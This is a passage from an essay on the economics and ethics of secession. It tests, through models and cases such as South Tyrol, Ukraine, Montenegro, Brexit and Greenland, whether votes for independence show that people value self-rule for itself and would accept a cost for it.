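The model shows only that people *could* pay for independence without valuing self-rule for itself. To see whether they do, the missing term has to go back in. Let b be the direct value of self-rule, meaning the part of the gain from independence that would remain if policies and incomes stayed the same. Let h be the heterogeneity cost that a region saves by leaving, and c the extra cost of governing itself. If its people vote on the merits as they see them, the region leaves when:

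h + b > c

A vote for independence is then evidence that voters estimate h and b together to be greater than c, but it doesn't show how much of the total comes from each. In two invented regions, the coast and the hills, independence costs £1,000 a head.

| | Coast | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in heterogeneity cost (h) | £1,200 | £200 |
| Direct value of self-rule (b) | £0 | £1,000 |
| Total gain from leaving | £1,200 | £1,200 |
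| Extra cost (c) | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Vote | Leave | Leave |

People on the coast want different schools and taxes, and would be happy to get them from a foreign ruler. People in the hills have few complaints about policy but want to govern themselves. Both regions would vote to leave if independence cost £1,150 and to stay if it cost £1,250. Even a perfect record of how each region would vote at every possible price would show only that both would pay up to £1,200, not why.

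This is an identification problem, which is the economist's name for a situation in which two explanations fit all the available data equally well. Those who see the price that peoples paid as a measure of how much they value self-rule have in effect assumed that h is zero. Those who treat independence purely as a purchase of better policies have assumed the same of b. (It could even be negative. A people that distrusts its own politicians might prefer to leave some decisions to outsiders, as the Bougainvilleans who asked for American rule in 1962 apparently did.)

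### Autonomy as a test

To tell the coast from the hills, one would have to change h without changing b, and autonomy comes fairly close to doing this. A region that controls its own schools, language, police and taxes can replace most of the policies its people disliked without paying for an army. Suppose autonomy removes nine-tenths of the policy differences. The coast would then gain only £120 from independence and will stay, while the hills would still gain £1,020 and will leave. The test is therefore whether the demand for independence persists once autonomy has removed most of the policy differences.

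South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province of Italy, had serious separatist disturbances in the 1960s, including some acts of terrorism. Spolaore recounts that a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria promised the province greater autonomy, with substantial powers over its own finances, and allowed it to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. South Tyrol has remained in Italy, and its main German-speaking party has since worked to defend and enlarge the province's autonomy rather than to leave.

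Scotland looks more like the hills. It has had its own parliament since 1999, which runs the schools, the health service, the police and the courts, but about 45 per cent of voters chose independence in 2014. Their vote is hard to explain if they wanted only Scottish policies in these areas, which Scotland already had.

But the British government still set most taxes and pensions, and it kept nuclear submarines on the Clyde, which many supporters of independence wanted removed. Autonomy almost never covers defence and foreign policy, which may be what people care about after a war. Someone fighting for independence who seems to value self-rule for itself might instead want a different defence policy, such as the removal of submarines.

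A central government can also take autonomy back, as Serbia did with most of Kosovo's in 1989 and as some Bougainvilleans may have feared. A voter who wants only suitable schools may therefore insist on independence to be sure of keeping them. South Tyrol is a better test than most places because a foreign government and an international court back its autonomy agreement, and the demand for independence did subside there.

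South Tyroleans may still have valued self-rule for itself. Autonomy is a form of self-rule, so it may have given them much of what they wanted directly, as well as the policies they preferred. If b in the hills fell from £1,000 to £300 once the hills had a parliament, people there would also vote to stay, and an observer would wrongly class them with the coast. So if demand for independence persists under secure and extensive autonomy, that is some evidence that people value full independence for itself, but if demand disappears, that is very little evidence that they don't value self-rule.

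Autonomy can also make leaving easier. A region with its own parliament, tax office and police already has much of what a new state needs, and its leaders have a platform to campaign from. Some scholars argue that the federal structures of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union made it easier for both to break up. In a model Spolaore published in 2010, more power makes regions less likely to secede only if they already have a great deal of it. In a centralised state, the model shows, a little more power can make them more inclined to leave. Support for independence after a small grant of autonomy may therefore reflect a fall in c and have nothing to do with b.

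Comparisons between regions are also unreliable because central governments tend to grant the most autonomy to the regions that seem most likely to leave. Autonomous regions will therefore often have stronger independence movements than others, even if autonomy did nothing to strengthen them. Following one region over time is safer, as is asking its people whether they would still want independence if it did not change policy.

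### Other things independence can buy

So far h has meant only a better fit between policies and wishes. Independence can also bring several other benefits that are not part of b. If autonomy does not provide them, the autonomy test will wrongly include them in b.

Income differences are the most obvious reason a region might want a different government. Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland published a model in 1997, which Spolaore summarises, in which regions differ only in their incomes, and people disagree only about how much the government should redistribute from rich to poor. A rich region gains by leaving because it no longer has to subsidise the others, which is a familiar complaint in Catalonia and Flanders. A poor region loses the subsidy, but may still want to leave if its typical voter wants a very different tax rate from the country's typical voter. Both kinds of region lose whatever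 efficiency the larger state provided. If that loss is small, rich regions in the model will often want to leave, and so will some poor ones.

Both rich and poor regions secede in the model, even though money is the only issue in dispute. This supports the doubt about Walker Connor's argument.

Oil and minerals can have a similar effect. In *The Political Economy of Secession*, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler argue that people in a region with valuable resources have a reason to see themselves as a separate people, because a separate people can claim the resources as its own. The national feeling may be sincere, but on this account its political strength comes from the resources. The Scottish National Party won about 11 per cent of the Scottish vote in 1970. It then campaigned on the slogan "It's Scotland's oil", and in October 1974 it won 30 per cent.

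Resources cannot explain everything about the Scottish movement, however. The oil price roughly halved in the months after the 2014 referendum, but support for independence did not collapse. Most resource-rich regions also have no serious movement to leave. Oil probably does more to strengthen an existing identity than to create one. If so, b and the money may be hard to separate even in principle, since people may come to care about their nation partly because it was once profitable to do so, and still care when it no longer is.

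Independence can also protect people from exploitation. In *The Foundations of Ethnic Politics* (2008), the political scientist Henry Hale compares Ukraine with Uzbekistan to explain why some Soviet republics were much keener to leave than others. He argues that people use a shared identity to judge who is likely to be in the same situation as they are, but act according to their interests. A union can make all its members richer and still be a bad choice for a member that expects the others to use their power against it.

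Ukraine's votes in 1991 fit this view well. In March, about 70 per cent of Ukrainian voters supported Gorbachev's proposal to preserve a reformed Soviet Union, but in December just over 90 per cent voted for independence. Between the two votes, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, and Ukraine's own leaders switched from recommending the union to recommending independence. If voters had valued independence so highly for itself, one would expect many more of them to have opposed the union in March.

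One could reply that Ukrainians wanted self-rule all along and changed their minds only about whether Moscow would let them have it within the union. On the same day in March, about 80 per cent agreed, in answer to a second question, that Ukraine should belong to a union on the basis of its own declaration of sovereignty. On this reading, independence was a means to self-rule, but Ukrainians could have wanted self-rule either for itself or as a defence against Moscow.

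The last of these benefits is a flourishing culture. The best-known argument about it comes from the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz. *National Self-Determination* (1990) begins with "encompassing groups", large groups whose culture shapes many parts of life, from food and holidays to the careers people admire. People belong to them mostly because they grew up in them. Members' self-respect depends partly on how the group is doing. If others despise or persecute it, its members suffer even when nobody has harmed them personally.

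Margalit and Raz think self-government is valuable when a group needs it to prosper. A group whose language is dying because the state's schools forbid it may have a strong case for independence, while a group that prospers within a larger state may have none. They reject the argument that people can fully express their membership of a group only in a state that the group rules, because people can take part in politics openly as members of a minority. Stilz, by contrast, thinks benevolent annexers would wrong a people even if they looked after its culture perfectly.

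People who hold this view do let the group judge for itself whether it needs self-government, within limits that protect minorities and neighbours. Their reason is practical and doesn't depend on valuing self-rule for itself. A group's members usually know more about its needs than outsiders do, and outsiders have often misjudged those needs in ways that suited themselves. This reason would weaken if an outside government proved a better judge.

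### Testing the model on Europe

*The Stability and Breakup of Nations* (Desmet, Le Breton and colleagues, 2009) examines whether the trade-off between size and fit helps explain real borders. Its model has regions instead of points on a line. The people of each country vote on the rate of a tax that pays for public goods, and everyone benefits less from those goods the more the country's regions differ in culture.

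They measure this loss for each region as the average cultural distance between a resident of the region and everyone in the country, including people in her own region. Suppose a country has one region of one million people and another of three million, at a cultural distance of 4 from each other. Three-quarters of the country is at distance 4 from someone in the small region, so her average is 3, while the average for someone in the large region is 1. A small minority therefore has more to gain from leaving, although it would also have to run a state with fewer taxpayers.

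Measuring cultural distance is harder. Desmet and colleagues use genetic distance between populations, which they treat as a record of how much the populations have mixed. They do not suggest that genes cause anyone's political views. Populations with similar genes tend to give similar answers in surveys of social values, even after allowing for language and geography. The measure can be inaccurate if ideas spread without people moving, such as through books, schools and churches.

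They then chose parameter values that would make the map of Europe stable, and slowly raised the cost of cultural difference to see which region would leave first. The Basque Country and Scotland were the most likely to leave. When they lowered the cost instead, to see which countries might merge, Austria and Switzerland were the most likely of 231 possible pairs, followed by Denmark and Norway. The first result fit events well in 2009, when the Basque Country and Scotland were the only regions of Western Europe whose governments had called for referendums on self-determination. It fits a little less well now, since it did not pick out Catalonia, whose government held a banned referendum in 2017.

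Yugoslavia was a harder test of the model. Slovenia and Croatia leave at the same parameter values at which Scotland and the Basque Country do not secede. Bosnia and Macedonia may then follow, while Montenegro always prefers to remain. In reality, Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on the same day in June 1991, Macedonia and Bosnia followed by 1992, and Montenegro stayed with Serbia until 2006. In the model, a culturally uniform Yugoslavia would have stayed together, so economic differences alone were not enough to break it up. But the order in which the republics left depended largely on economics. Slovenia was the richest republic, and Croatia was one of the largest.

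This is an impressive result for a model that leaves out politicians. But the evidence comes from only one country with six republics, and other theories fit it too. If Slovenes and Croats were chiefly afraid of Slobodan Milošević, we would also expect them to leave first, since they had the means.

More importantly, the exercise cannot separate h from b. Desmet and colleagues draw on earlier work by Alesina and others for two reasons why people might dislike living in a culturally mixed country. People with different backgrounds may want different public goods, or people may simply prefer the company of their own group. The model's form rests on the assumption that the first reason is the main one. Suppose Slovenes had been content with Yugoslav policies and had wanted to leave because they did not want Serbs to govern them. If that feeling is stronger between peoples who are further apart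 culturally, it would appear in the results as a high cost of cultural difference, and the model would fit just as well. The fit is therefore good evidence that h and b together matter alongside the economics, but it shows almost nothing about how much each contributes.

### Why trade makes small states cheaper

The cost of independence also depends on trade and the threat of war. If every country kept out foreign goods, a shoe factory in a nation of two million could sell to only two million people. It would have to stay small, its shoes would cost more, and the nation would be poorer. With free trade the factory can sell to the world, and the nation's size matters much less. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000), in *Economic integration and political disintegration*, modelled this effect and found support in the data that the economic benefits of being a large country are greater when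 countries trade less. Peace has a similar effect, since a small state that expects no invasion can manage with a small army.

The United Nations had 51 members in 1946 and 193 by 2012. If trade became freer and c fell, many regions would have left that would previously have stayed, even with h and b unchanged, so the increase is not by itself evidence of a growing desire for self-rule. Other things being equal, a secession when tariffs are high is therefore better evidence of a large h + b than one when trade is free.

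Trade does not always have this effect. When trade expanded greatly before 1914, states and empires mostly grew, partly because conquering a place was one way to open its markets. Small countries also depend on their neighbours to keep trade open, so a new state's leaders are counting on a policy they do not control. Alesina and colleagues note in a survey of the subject that small countries have a greater stake in free trade for this reason. A Slovene in 1990 could reasonably hope that his country would soon sell to all of Western Europe and that independence would cost him very little.

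## The view that no price was knowingly accepted

A Slovene who expected to lose very little by independence was not agreeing to give up much for it. Sceptics think most peoples who chose independence were in much the same position, because they either lost nothing by it or lost something they had never agreed to lose. If so, we can learn almost nothing from their choices about how strongly they wanted self-rule, even if they sincerely wanted it.

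### What independence has cost

To measure the economic cost of independence, economists need to estimate what the new state would have earned if it had not become independent. Comparing its income before and after independence is not enough, because much else would have changed anyway. Comparing it with the rest of the world is little better, since new states tend to start out poorer than established ones, and their growth usually slows in the years before independence.

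Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek (2022), in *The economics of state fragmentation*, made such estimates for countries that became independent between 1940 and 2016. They used synthetic control, which compares each new state with a weighted mix of other countries. They chose the weights so that the mix resembled the new state in income, schooling, life expectancy, trade and other characteristics during the ten years before independence. If the resemblance is close, the gap that opens between the new state and the mix afterwards is an estimate of the effect of independence.

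The working paper behind the article, Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek's *The Economics of State Fragmentation* (2016), illustrates the method with Ukraine. Ukraine's stand-in is a mix of 56 per cent Malaysia, 28 per cent Romania, 8 per cent South Korea and 8 per cent Australia. In the 1980s the mix's average income per head was within one per cent of Ukraine's, and the two had followed almost the same path since 1960. After 1991 Ukraine fell further behind the mix for five years and did not catch up in the next fifteen.

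Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek put Ukraine's income after twenty years at 82 per cent below the mix's. They appear to have read a gap in logarithms as a percentage, which is approximately right only for small gaps. A logarithmic gap of 0.82 is a shortfall of about 56 per cent. Even that figure assumes that a Ukraine still in the Soviet Union would have grown rather like Malaysia, one of the great successes of the period, which is hard to believe of any Soviet republic.

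Across all the new states, income per head in the tenth year of independence was on average about 24 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ, was 25 per cent. If the effects followed a bell curve, about one new state in six would have lost nothing or gained, and about as many would have lost roughly half their income.

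The working paper also contains rough counts of winners and losers, which are more favourable to independence than the bell curve. After Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek subtracted any gap that existed before independence, 60 to 80 per cent of new states had lost and the rest had gained. They then ran the same procedure on countries that had not become independent and found that these also tended to fall a little behind their stand-ins. This suggests that the method exaggerates losses, so they subtracted this shortfall too. About half the new states then had a long-run loss and 35 per cent had a long-run gain, so a leader who promised that independence would bring a gain was promising something possible.

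The outcome depended heavily on which state a people was leaving. By these estimates, former British colonies gained around 10 per cent in the medium run, while former French colonies lost about 20 per cent and former Belgian colonies had lost 50 per cent by their thirtieth year. If the figure for British colonies is even roughly right, much of the great wave of decolonisation provides no evidence of what people would give up for independence, because on average those colonies lost nothing.

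The Soviet republics initially did worst, but they were also replacing central planning with markets, which would have been painful whether or not they became independent. To allow for this, Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek looked at five communist countries that kept their borders: Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania. These also fell 20 to 40 per cent behind their stand-ins. When they subtracted a loss of this kind from the estimated loss for the new ex-communist states, more than half remained, and they attribute that remainder to independence.

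That estimate is probably too high. Unlike Poland, Ukraine had to cope with the collapse of the state that ran its railways, printed its money and bought its steel. It would have faced this even if it had voted to stay, because the Soviet government was falling apart by the autumn of 1991. The estimate compares independence with a working union, which nobody could offer Ukrainians.

### Yugoslavia and Montenegro

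War also makes the average hard to interpret. Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Marko Stermšek followed growth in the eight republics and provinces of the former Yugoslavia from 1956 to 2011. Rodríguez-Pose's *Does independence make countries wealthier?* reports that every republic became much poorer when it left, and that by 2011 only Slovenia and Macedonia were clearly richer than they had been in the early 1990s. But after allowing for war, sanctions and lost trade, the two researchers found that independence itself had made no difference to growth. Slovenia did well because it kept trading with the rest of the world and because its war lasted ten days and killed 62 people, whereas Bosnia's war lasted more than three years.

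A study that removes the effects of war is useful to a government planning a peaceful separation, but it may understate the losses from independence. If leaving brings a serious risk of war, the damage from war is part of those losses. Bosnians who voted for independence in 1992, for example, could not choose it without the risk of a siege.

Montenegro comes closer to a clean case. It left its union with Serbia without fighting in 2006, after 55.5 per cent voted for independence in a referendum. The European Union had set a threshold of 55 per cent. Montenegro already ran its own taxes and customs and used the euro, so independence changed few of its policies. Monastiriotis and Zilic (2019), in *The economic effects of political disintegration*, compared each country with a constructed stand-in. They found no gain for Serbia, but Montenegro's income per head rose well above its stand-in's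 soon after independence. That gain had disappeared by 2014, partly because foreign investment fell after the global financial crisis.

Monastiriotis and Zilic suspect that the early gain came from confidence, since policy had hardly changed. Investors may have noticed the new country and its attractive coast. A Montenegrin who voted to leave in the hope of a richer country got one for several years. Her vote may have expressed a deep attachment to self-rule, but she gave up no income for it at the time.

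### What Ukrainians were told in 1991

Ukraine did lose a great deal by becoming independent, so the question there is whether voters had agreed to it. *The December 1, 1991 Referendum/Presidential Election in Ukraine* (1992), a report by three staff members of the US Helsinki Commission who observed the vote, describes the campaign. All the presidential candidates urged a Yes vote. Between 10,000 and 20,000 activists from Rukh, the main independence movement, travelled to the east and south and handed out millions of leaflets. Ukrainian television and radio spent hours on the importance of a Yes vote and on Moscow's economic exploitation of Ukraine, which implied that Ukraine would be richer without Moscow.

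Ukrainians also had credible reasons for optimism. In 1990 Deutsche Bank ranked Ukraine first among the Soviet republics for economic prospects, and campaigners made good use of the ranking. Support for independence rose in polls from 63 per cent in September 1991 to 88 per cent by mid-November.

Voters also heard Mikhail Gorbachev and the central Soviet media warn of the difficulties and dangers of leaving. But many Ukrainians told the Helsinki Commission's staff that these attempts to frighten them had only made them more determined. A voter who distrusted Gorbachev and decided he was bluffing did not knowingly accept the hardships and dangers he described.

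Not all the voters were naive, however. The staff found that people appreciated the difficulties ahead, "especially in the economic sphere", and they seem to have expected some hard years, as many Guineans and Lithuanians did. The staff also reported disgust with the Soviet Union and a widespread feeling that life could hardly be worse in an independent Ukraine, which helped to win over people who were not ethnic Ukrainians. Voters who felt that life could hardly get worse were not agreeing to a sacrifice.

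Life did get worse, as hyperinflation destroyed people's savings and thousands of factories, mines and large farms closed. Looking back after thirty years, Global Voices (2021) describes the outcome as completely different from what Ukrainians had been promised. Valery Khmelko, a Kyiv sociologist who tracked opinion through these years, told an interviewer that support for independence fell from 76 to 56 per cent in the first two years, which he blamed on inflation and the drop in living standards (*Support for independence at record high*, published by the Kharkiv human rights group KHPG, 2014).

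About a quarter of the early supporters changed their minds when they learned what sacrifices independence was requiring. They may have liked the idea of governing themselves, but they had not agreed to sacrifice that much for it.

Campaigns elsewhere have not made voters choose between independence and money. According to Verdict, before Scotland's referendum in 2014 the first minister, Alex Salmond, promised each household an "independence bonus" of £2,000 a year. Barely an hour later, the British government promised them a larger sum for staying. A Scot could vote either way and believe she would be richer for it, depending on which government she trusted.

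### Do expectations follow loyalties?

People who want independence usually expect it to go well. This could be because expecting it to go well makes them want it, or because wanting it makes them optimistic. We can't tell which from an ordinary poll, since in both cases optimists would favor independence and pessimists would oppose it.

Catalonia is a useful case because opinion there changed so fast. In 2006 about 13 per cent of Catalans preferred independence to any other arrangement. By early 2015 polls suggested that it would win a referendum. Catalans had not come to feel much more Catalan, but Spain had been through a deep economic crisis, so many observers concluded that Catalans wanted to leave for financial reasons.

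In *Economic expectations and support for secession in Catalonia*, Muñoz and Tormos (2014) tested whether economic expectations affect support for independence. In ordinary survey data, national identity and party were most strongly associated with support, but expectations were also associated with it. People who thought the economy would improve were 18 percentage points more likely to support independence than people who expected no change or didn't know, and those who thought it would get worse were 11 points less likely. These figures control for identity and party, but they do not show whether the expectation or the support came first.

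In an experiment, Muñoz and Tormos gave some respondents a short passage arguing that an independent Catalonia would do well economically, and gave others a passage arguing that it would do badly. Respondents did not choose which passage they read, so any difference in support for independence between the groups had to come from the passages. *Economic considerations play only a limited role in explaining support for Catalonian independence* (2015) reports that the optimistic passage raised support by 5.6 per cent, mainly among people who felt both Catalan and Spanish.

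This effect looks small because the passage changed the economic expectations of only about 6 per cent of respondents. If both figures are shares of the whole group, support rose by almost one person for every person whose expectations changed. The ratio is based on small numbers, and the passage may have won some people over in another way, such as making independence sound respectable. Still, money seems to have mattered a lot to the few people whose expectations changed.

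The other 94 per cent are harder to interpret. One short passage is a weak test of anyone's convictions, but their expectations may well have followed their loyalties. If so, a committed supporter of independence has persuaded herself that it has no price, and her support is not evidence that she would pay one. It would also mean that money was not her reason, since she wanted independence before she believed the optimistic forecast. This supports the sceptics on whether people knowingly accepted a loss, and counts against anyone who thinks that they wanted independence for the income. To learn whether she would still support independence if she expected a loss, someone would have to state the loss when asking her.

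### A vote is almost free

Suppose a voter believes the gloomiest forecast. She is sure that independence will cost her £2,000 a year. But her vote matters only if the other votes are exactly tied, and suppose the chance of that is one in a million. The expected price of voting for independence is then:

£2,000 × 1/1,000,000 = £0.002

That is 0.2 pence a year. If she values the pride she gets from voting for independence at a penny, the vote is worth it to her, though she might never accept independence at £2,000 if the decision were hers alone.

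The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky built a theory of elections on this point in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). A shopper who picks the more expensive eggs gets them and pays for them, but a voter who picks independence gets whatever the majority picks and bears the consequences whichever way she voted. Her own vote gives her the satisfaction of expressing something, much as a football supporter enjoys cheering without supposing that her voice will win the match. Brennan and Lomasky call this expressive voting, and they think it explains much of what happens at elections. A majority might therefore vote for something that most of them would reject if each had to decide alone.

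The expected price of her vote is higher if she cares about other people. Suppose the country has five million inhabitants and each will lose £2,000 a year, or £10 billion in all. If she gives a stranger's loss a hundredth of the weight she gives her own, the country's loss matters to her as much as losing £100 million herself. With a one-in-a-million chance that her vote decides the result, its expected price is £100 a year, which is enough to make a careful person reconsider. So a vote is almost free only for someone who cares about nobody's money but her own, which is presumably not true of people who vote out of national feeling.

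But one in a million is a high estimate that suits a close race. In Ukraine in 1991 the Yes side won by more than 26 million votes, so the chance that a single ballot would decide the result was small enough for even a completely selfless voter to ignore. Voters therefore had the least reason to think about what they would sacrifice in the nearly unanimous referendums, even though those look like the best evidence that a people wants self-rule whatever the sacrifice.

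This objection matters only to the extent that people reason this way, and many plainly do not. They vote as if their own vote decided the result, which is partly why campaigns spend so much effort on household finances. The objection is also hard to combine with the one about promises. If voters ignore the economic consequences because one vote decides nothing, promises of prosperity can't explain how they voted. A sceptic can apply the two objections to different voters, but not to the same voter.

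Even a vote that requires no sacrifice expresses something. A voter who takes even a little pride in voting for independence must care about it to some degree. Expressive votes are therefore still evidence that people want self-rule, but they don't show how much people want it.

### Leaders who choose for others

A political leader's choice, unlike a voter's, may well decide the matter, and it may also win him a high office.

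Leonid Kravchuk had been the Ukrainian Communist Party's ideology secretary. By December 1991 he was campaigning as a nationalist, and he won the presidency with nearly 62 per cent of the vote. His main rival, the former political prisoner Vyacheslav Chornovil, said that "my program is 30 years old and Kravchuk's is three months old". Kravchuk may have been sincere by then. But he could expect to live well in an independent Ukraine whatever happened to the price of bread, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what a miner in Donetsk would have given up for independence.

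Unlike Ukrainians, Czechs and Slovaks never got a referendum on the end of Czechoslovakia. Their two prime ministers, Václav Klaus and Vladimír Mečiar, negotiated it in 1992, when polls found that fewer than four in ten on either side wanted it. Each man then headed the government of a sovereign state. An early estimate cited by Reynaerts and Vanschoonbeek put the short-term loss at 2.2 per cent of GDP for the Czech Republic and 5.7 per cent for Slovakia. Somebody knowingly accepted that price, but the Slovak people did not.

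Yet some leaders suffered heavily themselves. Chornovil and Levko Lukianenko, another of the candidates, had spent many years in Soviet prisons for demanding Ukrainian independence. They could foresee imprisonment and accepted it with no prospect of office. Arguments about promises, or about how little a vote demands, don't apply to them. They show that some people will give up almost anything for independence, but such people are rare everywhere, and a nation may admire them without wanting to follow their example.

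### Brexit

Britain's departure from the European Union is the best-documented case of a people voting on self-rule after experts had told it the price. The match is imperfect, because Britain was already an independent state and British ministers helped to make the laws that Leave voters objected to. But the Leave campaign's slogan was "Take back control", and voters seem to have taken it seriously. On the day of the referendum in June 2016, Lord Ashcroft polled more than 12,000 people on why they had voted as they did. Nearly half of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK, while only 6 per cent chose the economy.

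Voters in the Brexit referendum had heard plenty about the cost of leaving. The Treasury warned that it would make the average household £4,300 a year worse off by 2030. *Brexit's slow-burn hit to the UK economy*, by Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, puts the average forecast among economists at a loss of 4 per cent of GDP.

In an Ipsos MORI poll shortly before the vote, 70 per cent thought the Treasury's figure was false and 17 per cent thought it was true. In Ashcroft's poll, 69 per cent of Leave voters said the decision might make the country a bit better or worse off, but probably wouldn't make much difference either way. So the typical Leave voter expected leaving to cost little or nothing. Her vote is good evidence that she cared who made the decisions, but not that she would have given up £4,300 a year for it.

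A year later, in 2017, YouGov asked Leave voters directly whether significant damage to the economy would be a price worth paying for leaving. 61 per cent said it would, and 20 per cent said it would not. The share who said it would be worth it fell to 39 per cent when the question was about them or a relative losing a job.

Both answers are striking, especially the second, in which four in ten said they would put their own family's living at risk. But they risked nothing by saying so, and the side they had voted for was under daily attack when YouGov asked. Many also still expected no damage, which made it easier to say they would accept it. The drop from 61 to 39 per cent suggests that some people who called the damage "a price worth paying" meant only damage that fell on others.

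Brexit cost Britain more than most economists had predicted. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) estimate that by the end of 2025 it had reduced British GDP by 6 to 8 per cent and investment by 12 to 13 per cent. To reach these figures, they compared Britain with 33 other advanced economies, weighting those countries by five methods and averaging the results. They also compared British firms with each other, and found that firms that depended heavily on the EU for sales, supplies or workers grew faster than the others before 2016 but more slowly afterwards.

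Both methods can go wrong. Covid and the energy crisis did not hit every country equally, so Britain might have lagged behind the others even without Brexit. The comparison of firms assumes that Brexit did not affect firms without EU connections, but some of them may have gained from it, for instance because hiring became easier. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, though the comparison of countries tends to give larger losses.

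The economist Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, calls this result almost entirely wrong, though he grants that it would be odd to claim Brexit did no harm at all. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, puts the damage at 4 per cent. It gives the range of 6 to 8 per cent as £180 billion to £240 billion, which is roughly £2,600 to £3,500 a year for each of about 69 million people. Even half of that would be far more than "not much in it either way".

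In January 2025 YouGov found that 55 per cent of Britons thought Britain had been wrong to leave the European Union and 30 per cent thought it had been right. Part of the change in opinion since the 2016 referendum comes from people who were too young to vote in it. Among those who had voted Leave, only 18 per cent thought leaving had been wrong, and about two-thirds still thought it had been right.

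Some of these loyal Leavers surely know what Brexit has cost them and are content to pay it. But others may not know, even now, because the losses built up slowly, over years that also included a pandemic and a war in Europe, and households had no direct way to see how much they had lost to Brexit. Someone who blames Covid for her lower wages, or blames politicians for botching the departure, can stand by her vote without accepting that independence from Brussels has cost her anything.

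### Keeping independence after learning the cost

A good reply to the sceptics is that even if people voted in ignorance, their ignorance does not last. If they still want independence once they are poorer, they are no longer in the position of Sam with his wasabi.

Ukraine in the 1990s is a fair test of this view, because nobody there could miss the economic cost. At its lowest point in Khmelko's series, when prices were out of control, support for independence was still 56 per cent. In the second half of 1994 the economy was still getting worse, but the number of people who wanted to join Russia fell noticeably, mostly in the east and south, where the wish had been strongest. Support for independence then rose to 71 per cent. If people had wanted independence only for prosperity, support should have kept falling.

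However, Ukrainians' willingness to keep independence in 1994 does not show that they would have accepted the economic losses since 1991 to gain it. They could not return to the Soviet economy of 1985. At most, they could have joined Russia, which was in a deep slump of its own, though a less severe one. Keeping independence therefore meant giving up only the difference between two bad economies, which was considerably smaller than the loss since 1991.

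Khmelko's explanation for the recovery also suggests that Ukrainians wanted independence for reasons other than self-rule itself. Support rose after Russia went to war in Chechnya at the end of 1994. It slipped to almost 60 per cent in the financial crisis of 1997–98, then reached 72 per cent during the second Chechen war. It rose again in 2003, when Russia and Ukraine quarrelled over the island of Tuzla, and in 2008, when Russia invaded Georgia. For a mother in Kharkiv, independence was a means of keeping her son alive, because the army of an independent Ukraine could not send him to Grozny.

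The level of support is less certain than its rises and falls, because polls disagree. RFE/RL cites a survey by the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, in which 53 per cent supported independence in 2005, when Khmelko's figure was above 70. The Democratic Initiatives Foundation (2016), in *Poll: level of support for Ukrainian independence remains stable*, gives 70 per cent for 2006 and 67 per cent for 2011, with opinion in the south and east almost evenly split. The Razumkov Centre's figure for 2011 was 62.8 per cent, the highest since it began asking each year, according to KHPG's *Public Support for Independence never higher* (2011). In the same survey, half the respondents said Ukraine was not really an independent country.

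All of these polls found a majority in favour, even in the worst years. Fear of Russia's wars can explain the peaks in support but not the low of 56 per cent, which came before the first Chechen war and while Ukraine's economy was doing worse than Russia's. Some supporters were probably hoping for better times, and others may have distrusted Moscow long before that war. But they had lost their savings and knew it, and no campaign was then promising that independence would make them rich.

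## What people choose when the price is named

Most Ukrainians learned what independence cost only after they had it. Pollsters can ask people beforehand whether they would still want independence if it made them poorer. People risk nothing by answering, so it helps to compare their answers with how they vote or how their government budgets.

### Greenland and the Danish grant

Greenland, an Arctic island of about 57,000 people, most of them Inuit, is an autonomous part of the Kingdom of Denmark. It has had its own parliament since 1979, and a 2009 law set out how it could become independent after a referendum. Denmark still controls foreign policy, defence and the currency, and sends an annual grant that covers about half of Greenland's budget. The cost of independence is unusually easy to see because much of it is the potential loss of this one grant.

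Project Syndicate puts the grant at about $623 million a year, or roughly $11,000 for each Greenlander. Services that Denmark provides directly, such as defence, bring the total closer to $1 billion, or nearly $18,000 each. The grant alone equals almost a fifth of Greenland's GDP.

In January 2025 the polling company Verian interviewed 497 Greenlanders for two newspapers. Its *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025) reports that 56 per cent would vote for independence if a referendum were held that day, 28 per cent would vote against and 17 per cent did not know. But 45 per cent did not want independence if it lowered living standards even slightly. MPR News (2025) counts this group among the 84 per cent who wanted independence in principle, and reports that 9 per cent did not want it at all.

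On that reading, 39 per cent of Greenlanders wanted independence even at some cost to their living standards. Seven per cent are unaccounted for, and if they all felt the same way, the total would still be only 46 per cent. So the typical Greenlander, with half the population keener on independence than she is and half less keen, said in effect that she would pay nothing for it. (If the 45 per cent also includes people who oppose independence anyway, the share willing to pay something could be as high as 55 per cent. A differently worded poll in 2017 points the other way, since 78 per cent then opposed independence if it meant a lower standard of living.)

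More Greenlanders would vote for independence than would accept lower living standards to get it. If 56 per cent would vote Yes and only 39 per cent would accept the loss, at least 17 per cent would vote Yes but don't want independence on those terms. Presumably they expect their living standards not to fall.

It is harder to say how much the 39 per cent would pay, because the question didn't specify a sum. Someone who would give up a summer holiday for independence counts the same as someone who would give up $11,000 a year. Some of the 39 per cent may also not expect to lose the grant, since a small majority in Verian's poll thought Denmark should go on supporting Greenland financially after independence.

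### Whether Greenlanders believe in the price

Other evidence suggests that many supporters of independence expect no economic cost. In 2018 the economist Gustav Agneman and his colleagues interviewed people in 13 towns and settlements across Greenland. Agneman reports in *Trump wants Greenland* that two-thirds thought Greenland should become independent at some point, while those with a preference were evenly split on how they would vote that day. The Copenhagen Post's *Most Greenlanders want independence at some point in the future* reports that 62.7 per cent in the same survey thought independence would benefit the economy. Danish money then paid for about 52 per cent of public spending, according to ArcticToday's *A rare poll hints at real differences between Danish and Greenlandic thinking*. Agneman remarked that the two sides saw the economic consequences so differently that "they can't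 both be right".

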